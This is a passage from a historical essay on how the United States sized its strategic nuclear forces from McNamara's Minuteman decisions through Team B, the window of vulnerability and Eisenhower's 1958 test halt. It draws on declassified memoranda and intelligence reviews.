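Most of Kennedy's advisers thought McNamara was asking for too much. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) records their views after the secretary of state, several White House advisers and the Budget Bureau had reviewed the plans. McNamara had persuaded them that the country did not need a larger force than he proposed, but they thought his analysis "also suggests that lower force levels would suffice", especially given the latest intelligence. They asked why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already approved could threaten about 150. They also warned that building more than retaliation required might lead the Soviet Union to expand its own forces when it otherwise would not.

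The advisers expected the public to object that even McNamara's programme was too small. Many Americans believed that security required "ever-increasing" missile forces, and no administration had yet told them that the country was approaching the number it needed. Kennedy had encouraged that belief in his campaign. The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy on the White House staff, pressed for cuts but failed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Desmond Ball's history of the programme, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes its size largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the armed services and Congress.

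McNamara had military reasons too. He rejected "minimum deterrence", a force able to destroy Soviet cities but not to attack Soviet forces. If deterrence failed, he wanted to be able to destroy bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had not yet used, and he thought a smaller force would do less to protect America's allies. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because it was almost certainly unachievable and might provoke an arms race.

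A force between those extremes had no obvious size. McNamara's planners listed 200 urban and industrial targets for both 1965 and 1967. Leitenberg (2026) points out that large cities cannot move and their number hardly changes, so planners can work out how many weapons they need to threaten them. But the planners allowed for anything from 400 to 1,100 hardened ICBM sites in 1967, and every new Soviet silo would add another target. The part of the standard that concerned Soviet forces therefore worked rather like a ratio of American to Soviet weapons.

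The final number of Minuteman missiles remained unsettled for years. On 22 November 1963, Major W. Y. Smith of the White House staff wrote about a choice between 950 and 1,200 (*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*). Kaysen thought 950 could do almost the same job but did not press for the lower figure. McNamara eventually settled on 1,000, all in silos.

Smith doubted the method behind all these numbers. McNamara argued that extra missiles brought diminishing returns, but that does not show where to stop, because another missile is still worth buying if its benefit exceeds its cost. On the Pentagon's own figures, adding 450 missiles to a force of 950 would cost about $2.7 billion and might save 45 million American and West European lives in a war that the United States began, or about $60 a life. Smith thought this might be an absurd way to decide the matter, but it followed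 from the method.

Smith also asked whether Kennedy should be satisfied with 1,786 American ICBMs and Polaris missiles in 1967 against some 1,980 Soviet missiles facing the West. The Soviet total included shorter-range missiles that could hit Europe but not the United States, along with some reloads. Counting these made a large American lead look like a deficit.

### The greater-than-expected threat

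Intelligence agencies gave McNamara a range of probable Soviet forces. His planners also tested American forces against a "greater-than-expected threat", a combination of Soviet weapons beyond what the agencies forecast. In one version, which he described to President Johnson in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), the Soviet Union would deploy both accurate ICBMs with several separately aimed warheads and a fairly sophisticated defence against American missiles.

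McNamara did not think this likely, but he judged the Soviets technically capable of it within the next ten years. The idea came from recent American progress, which would pose a much more severe threat "if duplicated by the Soviets". A technical success that extended the American lead therefore also increased the threat the Pentagon planned for.

The forecasts in the same paper were much less alarming. Soviet figures for heavy bombers include tankers.

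| | ICBMs: US / USSR | Submarine missiles: US / USSR | Heavy bombers: US / USSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1965 | 854 / 224 | 464 / 120–140 | 630 / 205–220 |
| Mid-1967 | 1,054 / 420–476 | 656 / 120–190 | 465 / 185–215 |
| Mid-1970 | 1,054 / 500–800 | 656 / 120–220 | 255 / 155–195 |

A force quickly looks too small when planners allow for several things going wrong at once. To destroy its target, a missile must survive the enemy's attack, work properly and get past any defence. Suppose the most likely chance of success at each stage is 80 per cent, but it could be as low as 50 per cent. These invented figures show how many weapons a country would need to deliver 400.

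| Stages assumed to go badly | Weapons that arrive | Weapons needed to deliver 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 781 |
| One | 32% | 1,250 |
| Two | 20% | 2,000 |
| All three | 12.5% | 3,200 |

The cautious planner in the last row buys four times as many weapons as the planner in the first. The setbacks this planner prepares for may be related, since a rival with better technology could both destroy more missiles on the ground and stop more in flight. If they were unrelated, they would be very unlikely to all happen at once.

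McNamara's calculations in 1961 followed the same pattern. The force he recommended for 1967 would have 4,180 weapons on alert. After a Soviet attack, 3,028 would reach their targets under optimistic assumptions, 1,508 under middling ones and 638 under pessimistic ones. At those rates, delivering 400 weapons would require about 550, 1,100 or 2,600 on alert. He called the worst case "relatively improbable", though it did not include a Soviet missile defence.

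McNamara used the worst case to argue against the services' larger force as well as for his own programme. In that case, his force would deliver only 638 weapons but would still destroy 68 per cent of the industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities. The services' force would deliver three times as many weapons and destroy the same share. He concluded that the extra $10 billion would buy very little. That was true for cities, but even in the worst case the larger force would do far better against some military targets. For example, it would destroy 97 per cent of unprotected ICBM sites, compared with 43 per cent for his.

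McNamara was also insuring against a Soviet surprise by expanding production capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month, and he was confident that he would learn of an unexpectedly large Soviet build-up in time to respond. This was an argument for ordering fewer missiles until such evidence appeared. But a new silo-based missile would take about 26 months from order to deployment, and LeMay warned that delaying the decision would disrupt the programme.

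### Assured destruction as a ceiling

In 1962 McNamara publicly favoured striking Soviet forces before cities, but this gave the air force a reason to request more missiles whenever the Soviet Union built some. *In the Shadow of MAD*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised McNamara (not the Kaufmann who wrote on threat inflation), remembered him repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" McNamara moved away from this strategy, and by late 1963 was stressing "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society.

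This was a standard of sufficiency, close to the one Oppenheimer's committee had used in 1949. It was a test of whether the force was large enough and did not describe what the United States would actually attack in a war. McNamara was still willing to spend some money on limiting damage to the United States, but only after meeting the first requirement.

To use the standard, the Pentagon had to decide how much destruction was enough. In early 1965 McNamara suggested destroying between a quarter and a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon office that made the calculations, described the lower figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial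 Note* on the book, they called the requirement a "judgment" by the secretary that the president and Congress accepted.

Some arithmetic supported the judgement. Enthoven and Smith's table shows the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
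| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy more than half of Soviet industry, and the second 100 would add 13 percentage points. Going from 400 to 800 would add only one percentage point, because the largest cities would already be in ruins and the extra warheads would fall on smaller places. The table helps explain why McNamara saw little point in paying for many more warheads, though it does not prove that killing a fifth of the population would deter Soviet leaders when killing a tenth would not.

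Assured destruction limited the damage that the United States needed to be able to inflict, but planners could still justify more weapons by assuming that fewer would reach their targets. In 1965 McNamara told Johnson that the country must be able to inflict the required damage "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". In 1967 he said that 400 delivered warheads would be enough to destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, while the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. The difference was mainly an allowance for weapons that might not survive or get through.

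### Multiple warheads

McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles in his 1965 plans but proposed to replace the early ones with improved models. One of these, Minuteman III, would carry several warheads that could each strike a different target. He also recommended further development of Poseidon, a larger missile for the Polaris submarines. The navy would equip Poseidon with multiple warheads too.

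Missiles with multiple warheads were a straightforward way to overcome missile defence. If 100 missiles with one warhead each face 100 perfect interceptors, nothing gets through. If each missile carries three warheads, 200 warheads get through. The defender then needs 200 more interceptors to stop them all, although the attacker has built no more missiles. Multiple warheads also allowed the same missile force to cover more targets, which made them attractive even if no defence appeared.

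The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow that was expected to begin operating in 1967 or 1968, according to a Pentagon summary published by the National Security Archive. Analysts also worried about a second system in the north-west, though McNamara reported in 1965 that, judging by its simple electronics, it might not work against missiles. He added that Soviet work on missile defence had been sporadic and had run into difficulties. Even so, another paper published by the Archive described multiple warheads as the "principal" means of assuring deterrence into the 1970s.

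The Soviet defence never reached the size the planners had feared. The second system turned out to be an anti-aircraft system, and the Moscow system ended up with 64 interceptor launchers. In May 1969 an American officer argued, in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), that the United States had little need for more information about Soviet missile defence, because it had already built or programmed enough forces to overwhelm a far larger defence than the intelligence agencies then expected.

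Both countries needed years to develop their weapons, so waiting for a complete Soviet system might have left the United States exposed for a time. That risk justified developing multiple warheads, but it was a weaker reason to deploy them once the Soviet system had proved small. The United States still began deploying them in 1970, so the number of warheads grew even though the number of missiles was held at 1,000.

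### McNamara's explanation

McNamara explained the build-up in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, now known as *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that security meant "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. In 1961, by his account, the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but enough industry to build many more. American officials had no evidence that it planned to use all this capacity but could not rule it out, so they built up Minuteman and Polaris as insurance.

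McNamara then admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal, and that its superiority was greater than it had intended or required. He called the process an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side responds to what the other does and even what it might realistically do. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later attacked this account of the arms race. At the end of the speech, McNamara announced a limited American missile defence against China, although he had just warned that a large one against the Soviet Union would lead the Soviets to build more missiles.

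McNamara said that his country had more than it needed, which was rare for a serving defence secretary. Poor information explains only part of the excess. In September 1961 he expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, and he planned to have about 850 American ICBMs by then. He noted at the time that this would equal the Soviet force even if the air force's highest forecast proved right. His own forecast was good. Garthoff records that Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers in 1963–65.

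### The case for the build-up

McNamara's defenders can point out that he refused much of what the services asked for. He approved fewer than half as many Minutemen as the air force wanted. In 1965 the services proposed strategic programmes costing $50.5 billion over five years, and he recommended $27.3 billion. He turned down a large missile defence, a new interceptor aircraft and full-scale development of a new bomber. Annual funding for strategic offensive forces fell by about 42 per cent between the 1962 and 1965 budgets, although the force kept growing as missiles already on order arrived.

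The programme was smaller than the services had requested, but that does not show it was moderate, because a high request can make almost any smaller number seem moderate. Kennedy's advisers had compared the programme with what the country needed and found it too large.

The stronger defence is that the new missiles made the United States safer because they were much harder to destroy than bombers, a benefit that weapon totals do not measure. In 1961 the American force consisted mainly of bombers, which a surprise attack might destroy on the ground. McNamara planned to cut them from 1,720 to 710 by 1967 while adding missiles in silos and submarines. A president with these missiles did not have to launch them at the first warning. This addressed the danger that the Gaither committee had identified in 1957 and was a good reason to build many of the missiles, though not necessarily 1,000 Minutemen.

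The American missiles could look more threatening from Moscow than from Washington. According to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and some of them apparently expected a period of outright American missile superiority. By September 1963 Kennedy's senior officials agreed that such a strike would be futile, but Soviet planners could not rely on that judgment.

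Later Soviet building gave the cautious planners some support. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Soviet Union was deploying hardened ICBMs faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast. The Pentagon had planned for a "higher than expected" case, and the new pace was still within it, so the allowance for faster Soviet building had covered a real error in the estimate. This does not prove that the allowance had been the right size in 1961, or that the Soviet Union would have built as many missiles if the United States had built fewer.

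## Soviet forces underestimated, then overestimated, 1962–1989

McNamara warned that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs faster than forecast, but his warning was too mild. The Soviet force grew from 209 launchers in 1965 to 1,371 in late 1970, about 300 more than the United States had and far more than any of the agencies had forecast in the mid-1960s. These repeated underestimates are the best evidence against the view that Washington always exaggerates its rivals' strength.

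### Six years of low forecasts

Garthoff compares the National Intelligence Estimates with later counts of Soviet ICBM launchers.

| Estimate made | For | Launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

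The agencies were usually right about the next year or two, because satellites photographed silos while the Soviets were still building them. But they misjudged how many silos the Soviets would eventually build. In 1964 even the air force, which normally gave the highest estimates, expected only 600 to 900 launchers by 1970.

The guess depended on an assumption about Soviet aims. In 1964 the agencies wrote, without dissent, that they did not believe Moscow would try to match the number of American missiles and bombers. They thought it wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred protected missiles would provide. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also mainly wanted to deter attack, yet was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. Only a few years earlier, during the missile gap, analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted to disarm America.

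*The Track Record in Strategic Estimating* (February 1976), a review of these forecasts by three analysts that the CIA later released, found that the estimates of the 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build a large force. But on missile defence, it found that the estimates had exaggerated Soviet willingness to defend places other than Moscow. According to Garthoff, some forecasts allowed for up to 7,000 interceptor launchers, but by 1974 treaty limits held the Soviet Union to 100.

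### Wohlstetter's count

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter brought the low forecasts to public attention in his 1974 article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" He was attacking the popular view, encouraged by McNamara's 1967 speech, that American overestimates drove the arms race.

Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress from 1962 onwards with the numbers of Soviet missile launchers and bombers that later appeared. In 42 of 51 comparisons, the actual number exceeded the top of the forecast range. The middle of the range was too high only twice, and the bottom never was. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with a race driven by exaggerated fear. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but thought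 the popular belief in a race had some justification because each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes.

Critics objected to Wohlstetter's selection. He started in 1962, which left out the bomber and missile gaps that had done most to create the belief he was attacking. He also counted launchers and so left out missile defence, which the same agencies had overestimated. The 51 comparisons are less independent than they look, since one mistake about where the Soviet build-up would stop could make several years of forecasts wrong.

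Wohlstetter's figures still refute the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it built too much. McNamara's planners also prepared for a "greater-than-expected" threat, so the United States could underestimate Soviet forces and still build against an exaggerated threat.

### Sufficiency and essential equivalence

The Soviet build-up also changed the standard. As a candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon promised to restore clear military superiority. A week after taking office he told reporters that he preferred the word "sufficiency". A presidential directive of June 1969 gave it four tests:

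- American forces could survive an all-out surprise attack and retaliate strongly enough to deter one;
- the Soviet Union would have no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
- the Soviet Union could not do significantly more damage to the United States than it would suffer itself;
- American defences could keep the damage from a small or accidental attack low.

Only the first test resembled the fixed task that Oppenheimer's committee had in mind. The third compared the two countries, so a Soviet improvement could make the United States fail it even if American forces could still do everything they had done before. Nixon had still lowered the standard, because a country could pass these tests without being ahead.

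American officials gave up the claim to superiority as the United States was losing its lead in numbers of missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union passed it in ICBM launchers in 1969 and in total long-range missiles and bombers in 1973. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and was putting more warheads on each missile instead. By Garthoff's figures, it was still well ahead in total warheads and bombs, another important measure, in 1980, with 9,200 to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

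The standard soon began to rise again. In 1972 Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Two years later the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, adopted "essential equivalence", which required American forces to be roughly equal to Soviet forces overall and to be seen as equal by other governments. Greenwood and Nacht, in *The New Nuclear Debate* (1974), described a "widespread and deep-seated dissatisfaction" with the premises of American strategic weapons policy. President Carter's administration kept the new standard and stated that the American position must not be seen as inferior, which meant that the United States could fall short without losing any weapons if enough people came to believe it was behind.

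In 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the arms agreements, dismissed nuclear superiority as meaningless. By 1979, he thought American superiority had been valuable and was concerned that the Soviets were approaching superiority (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s gave critics of the CIA a good argument. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that independent experts examine the same secret evidence as the agencies and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. At the time, some of the board's members were helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente and the arms limitation talks.

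Two of the outside panels dealt with technical questions, and the third, which became famous as Team B, dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, NSC 68's main author. The panel acknowledged in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members were chosen because they had a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies. They had twelve weeks to see whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested.

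The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* supports the idea of an outside review and credits Team B, the outside panel, with some valid criticisms. The senators thought the exercise was less useful than it might have been because the board and the CIA director had arranged for Team B to represent only one segment of opinion.

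Team B made its strongest case about past estimates. It showed that from 1962 to 1975 the agencies kept assuming a modest Soviet deterrent while Soviet launchers multiplied. It also noted that new evidence had roughly doubled the American estimate of Soviet military spending in 1970. The higher figure suggested that Soviet leaders were willing to bear a heavier burden than analysts had thought, but it did not change the number of missiles that satellites had counted.

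The panel's reasoning was much weaker where it had little evidence. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean, and the agencies thought it had little chance of doing so within ten years. Team B knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting submarines by means other than sound, and found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested this could mean that the Soviets had already "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems". A simpler explanation was that the research had not succeeded. Team B could reasonably say that the chance of Soviet success was above zero, but it treated a lack of evidence as a possible sign of a hidden weapon, much as Strategic Air Command officers had done with their photographs of barns.

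CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union meant its new bomber, the Backfire, for targets in Europe and China. Team B acknowledged some evidence for this, including the small number of Soviet tanker aircraft and the short training flights. But every Backfire the Americans had seen could refuel in the air, and the panel noted that the United States planned to use its own shorter-range FB-111 against the Soviet Union by refuelling it. This was a fair point about what the Backfire could do, but it also assumed that the Soviets would behave as Americans did, a fault that Team B called "mirror-imaging".

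The table compares some of Team B's views with the outcomes that Garthoff gives.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | Programme would "continue apace" | None deployed |
| SS-20 intermediate-range missile | Soviet Union might convert it into an ICBM | None converted |
| Missile defence | Mobile equipment could help create a significant defence | No mobile system |
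| Military spending | Civilian needs would not restrain strategic forces | Growth in military spending had just slowed |

Some of these were warnings about possibilities, which later events cannot strictly disprove. But Garthoff finds that almost all of the panel's criticisms of the current estimate proved wrong, and that its corrections on important points always made the threat look larger. This resembles Kaufmann's second mark of inflation, a consistent run of worst-case claims about unrelated matters. Team B would have denied that the matters were unrelated. It argued that all the Soviet programmes served a single purpose, the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the agencies missed this because they looked at each programme in isolation.

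### The argument about Soviet doctrine

Pipes later defended that interpretation in *Team B*. He argued that many Americans had adopted the scientists' view that nobody could win a nuclear war, so nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence. Team B thought the agencies had wrongly attributed this view to Soviet leaders, whose military writers treated nuclear war as a continuation of politics and discussed how to win it. The Soviet Union was also building shelters for workers and had more than 700 hardened command posts and similar facilities. The panel asked why Soviet leaders would prepare so thoroughly to survive a war if they believed in deterrence alone.

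Good evidence supported part of this. A 1973 paper in the CIA collection shows that Soviet target lists consisted of missile sites, other military installations and centres of industry and government, and did not mention killing the population as an aim. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments of rivals.

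Armed forces prepare for wars that their governments do not expect to win. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a Soviet high command that understood what nuclear war would do and wanted to avoid it at "all costs". In 1968 a Soviet defence ministry study found that the country could not win such a war even by striking first. By the late 1960s Soviet officials also accepted that nuclear forces served to deter. Meanwhile, they had concluded from the American ICBM fields that the missiles there were first-strike weapons, and Team B drew a very similar inference about the Soviets.

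The shelters also offered less protection than they seemed to. By 1980 the CIA estimated that an American attack would quickly kill about 85 million Soviet citizens if they had little warning, and 15 million even if the government had fully evacuated the cities and sheltered people. Team B had suggested that the Soviet Union might hold its losses to an acceptable level.

The panel's influence is harder to judge. Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect on the estimates beyond making some CIA language more cautious. But it encouraged the military intelligence chiefs, who argued in the December 1976 estimate that Soviet leaders thought they could gain the ability to fight a nuclear war and dominate the world afterwards. The State Department's analysts rejected that claim.

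### The window of vulnerability

Team B's ideas reached the public mainly through the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American ICBMs in their silos. This issue had already caused disputes over intelligence estimates in 1969. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had publicly claimed that a version of the SS-9, a very large Soviet ICBM, carried several separately aimed warheads. When a draft estimate contradicted him, Kissinger asked the CIA director to "clarify" it. Laird also objected to a passage stating that the Soviets could not expect to attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and the director deleted it later that year. The State Department restored it as a dissent. Within about a year, all the agencies agreed that the missile did not carry separately aimed warheads.

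By the late 1970s the Soviet Union did have missiles of this kind. The United States had 1,054 ICBM silos, and an attacker would probably aim two warheads at each, for a total of 2,108. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so about 210 missiles would be enough. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), such an attack could in theory destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs using 210 of the Soviet Union's 1,400. People who feared this used the term "window of vulnerability" for the years until the United States could protect or replace its missiles.

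The result depended heavily on accuracy. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *C* of their target, a standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys its silo:

**P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)**

The chance that two independent warheads destroy it is 1 − (1 − P)². The figures below are invented and assume that *R* is 200 metres and every missile works.

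| Typical miss, *C* | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads destroy it | Surviving silos of 1,054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 metres | 71% | 91% | 90 |
| 200 metres | 50% | 75% | 264 |
| 250 metres | 36% | 59% | 434 |

A 100-metre difference in the estimated miss distance changes the number of surviving silos almost fivefold. The first explosion at a silo might also destroy or deflect the second warhead aimed at it, and nobody had ever tested an attack on this scale.

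American intelligence agencies revised their forecasts of the Soviet threat to Minuteman as their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy changed. In 1973 they expected a high threat by 1982. In 1978, after Soviet missiles performed better than expected in tests, they brought the date forward to 1980–81. They realised only in 1983 that they had overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and in their next full estimate they moved the date to the early 1990s.

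Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left most American weapons untouched, because ICBMs carried a little under a quarter of the country's warheads and bombs. The rest were on submarines and bombers. Nitze and others replied that the surviving submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy silos, so the president could use them only against cities and similar targets. The Soviet Union would still have nearly 1,200 ICBMs and could destroy American cities in return. They argued that the president might therefore give in, and that a Soviet leader who expected this could use the threat of attack in a crisis.

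The scenario required a Soviet leader to risk his country on the assumptions that his missiles would work as planned the first time, that the Americans would leave theirs in the silos for the half hour before the warheads arrived, and that a president who had just lost millions of people to fallout would not respond. Podvig concludes that the theoretical capability probably could not have produced real political gains. An argument in The New York Review of Books at the time was weaker because it relied on twenty years of predictions about the Soviet threat, and Wohlstetter had shown that many of the official ones were too low.

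The agencies also disagreed about who should compare American and Soviet forces. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, began including calculations of what the opposing forces could accomplish in a war, which made Soviet forces look less formidable than simple counts did. The military intelligence chiefs protested that only the Pentagon should assess American forces, and the 1980 estimate appeared with two rival sets of key judgements. Turner replied that the Defense Department should not "control all comparisons" of its forces with others. Under his successor, the CIA agreed to leave such comparisons out of the estimates.

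### The margin of safety

Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on restoring a "margin of safety", and his party's platform called for military superiority. This set a higher standard than equivalence, although Reagan attached no number to it. His administration cited estimates that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged about 2 per cent a year, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Garthoff records that Reagan's officials then stopped mentioning the subject.

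Reagan wanted to deploy a new ten-warhead ICBM, the MX or Peacekeeper, but could not find a way to base it that was both safe from attack and acceptable to Congress. In January 1983 he asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general, to examine the problem. In an interview with WGBH, Scowcroft recalled "a feeling of rancor" in Congress towards the Defense Department after the last basing plan collapsed. He began by asking influential members of Congress for their views, so that they would feel part of the process.

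The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted that Soviet missiles threatened American missile silos but argued that the government should judge its missiles, bombers and submarines together. An attacker could not easily surprise both the silos and the bomber bases. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit the bases within about 15 minutes, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Soviet ICBMs could destroy the silos but took about 30 minutes to arrive. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the president would have time to launch the American ICBMs. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, the bombers would have time to take off. The American submarines at sea would survive in either case.

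Ten years earlier, in the 1973 estimate, the agencies had made the basic point that a threat to Minuteman would not threaten the American deterrent as a whole. The commission still recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming, a plan Reagan endorsed, according to the Office of the Historian. It wanted the missiles partly to show national resolve and partly to match the Soviet ability to attack hardened targets. For the longer term it favoured a small missile with one warhead, which would be a less tempting target. So the commission did not treat the window of vulnerability as an emergency, but its recommendations did not reduce the demand for new weapons. Its approach made political sense, but it was awkward for anyone who had argued that the country needed the MX because missiles in those silos were unsafe.

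### The CIA reviews its record

In *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (April 1989), the CIA reviewed about three decades of estimates and acknowledged that the agencies had missed the build-up of the 1960s. During the 1970s they forecast the number of Soviet missiles and bombers accurately, helped by arms agreements whose limits they expected the Soviet Union to respect. Their worst later errors were in predicting how quickly the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with better ones.

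Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would replace its missiles and bombers. In 1975 the US intelligence agencies expected it to replace more than 90 per cent of them within ten years, and it replaced less than 60 per cent. The estimate published in 1985, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, drew on real evidence, including preparations to deploy two new mobile ICBMs. The agencies then forecast that almost the whole ICBM force would be new within a decade. By 1989, more than a third of the way through that period, only about 10 per cent of the force was new. Of 17 weapon systems forecast since 1970, the agencies had expected ten too early, six at about the right time and one too late.

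Warhead forecasts had similar errors. Garthoff, who used the same review, notes that from 1978 to 1985 even the lowest forecast exceeded the number of warheads the Soviet Union deployed. In most of Wohlstetter's comparisons for the previous decade, even the highest forecast had been too low.

The two errors were connected. According to the CIA's reviewers, analysts had used the rapid Soviet build-up of the late 1960s to predict how fast later missiles would appear, but the Soviet Union never came close to that pace again. Analysts had also misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, and had not foreseen that technical problems and arms control would delay some weapons. They had given little weight to Soviet economic difficulties, although Team B had criticised them for giving these too much.

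The reviewers recommended that each new estimate include a comparison with all the forecasts of the previous ten years. The agencies had been adjusting their figures a little at a time, so a comparison with the previous year alone could hide a decade of errors in the same direction.

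## When a leading state did hold back, 1958–1992

Between 1958 and 1992 three American presidents stopped testing, making or deploying certain weapons without waiting for a treaty. Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests in 1958, Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. If they held back because they thought their lead was large enough, their decisions show that a lead can sometimes be enough, but the decisions are much weaker evidence about leads if the presidents had other reasons.

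### Stopping while ahead

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records a White House meeting a few weeks after Sputnik. Eisenhower recalled that he had often said the United States should agree to stop testing if it was ahead in nuclear weapons, "in order to freeze our advantage". Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, thought the United States had already waited too long to stop. Eisenhower's science advisers believed that the warhead for the coming Soviet ICBM had a weakness, and Rabi warned that the Soviets would almost certainly fix it if they kept testing. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted some of the advisers' assumptions and pointed out that the Soviets could always steal American secrets.

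In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe explained why more tests might shrink the American lead. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of warhead by the end of the year, after the Hardtack test series. But the explosive power that designers can get from a given weight has a practical limit, and American designers were already close to it for heavy warheads. With unlimited testing, both countries would approach the same limit, and the Soviet Union would improve faster because it had further to go.

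Suppose the limit is 100, and a country covers half the remaining distance to it with each new series of tests.

| | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| After one more series each | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| After two more series each | 97.5 | 90 | 7.5 |

Both countries end up with better weapons, but the American lead halves each time. If both stop now, it stays at 30. The panel did not expect a real halt to preserve the lead so exactly, because it thought espionage would help the Soviets even without tests. It also thought the United States could still improve its light warheads considerably by testing.

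The President's Science Advisory Committee concluded in April 1958 that halting nuclear testing after the Hardtack series would favour the United States. That summer, a White House science paper attached to the *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* argued that an earlier halt would have preserved a much greater advantage.

The Pentagon accepted that the United States was ahead but still opposed a halt. Quarles (1958), the deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)* that a lead in warhead technology was "not an adequate index of relative military posture". He thought American missiles needed to fire more quickly and carry better warheads because the Soviets could choose when to attack. The Soviets could also make up for inferior warheads with bigger rockets or more of them. Supporters and opponents of a halt therefore agreed fairly closely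 on the estimated lead but disagreed about how large it needed to be. Quarles would accept a halt only as part of a wider agreement that also covered stockpiles and surprise attack.

American officials were much less willing to freeze a technology in which they believed they were behind. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) encloses a record of a meeting that Dulles held in April as secretary of state. He told his advisers that the Soviet Union seemed significantly ahead in ballistic missiles, and that an early end to missile tests might leave the Soviets with a working force and the United States without one. James Killian, the president's science adviser, said his committee was very worried that Moscow might propose this. The size of the perceived lead therefore affected what these officials were prepared to stop, even though they were wrong about who would have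 more missiles.

Dulles cared more about foreign opinion. Fallout had frightened people around the world, and at the end of March the Soviet Union had announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. He warned that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it showed that it favoured reducing arms. He asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

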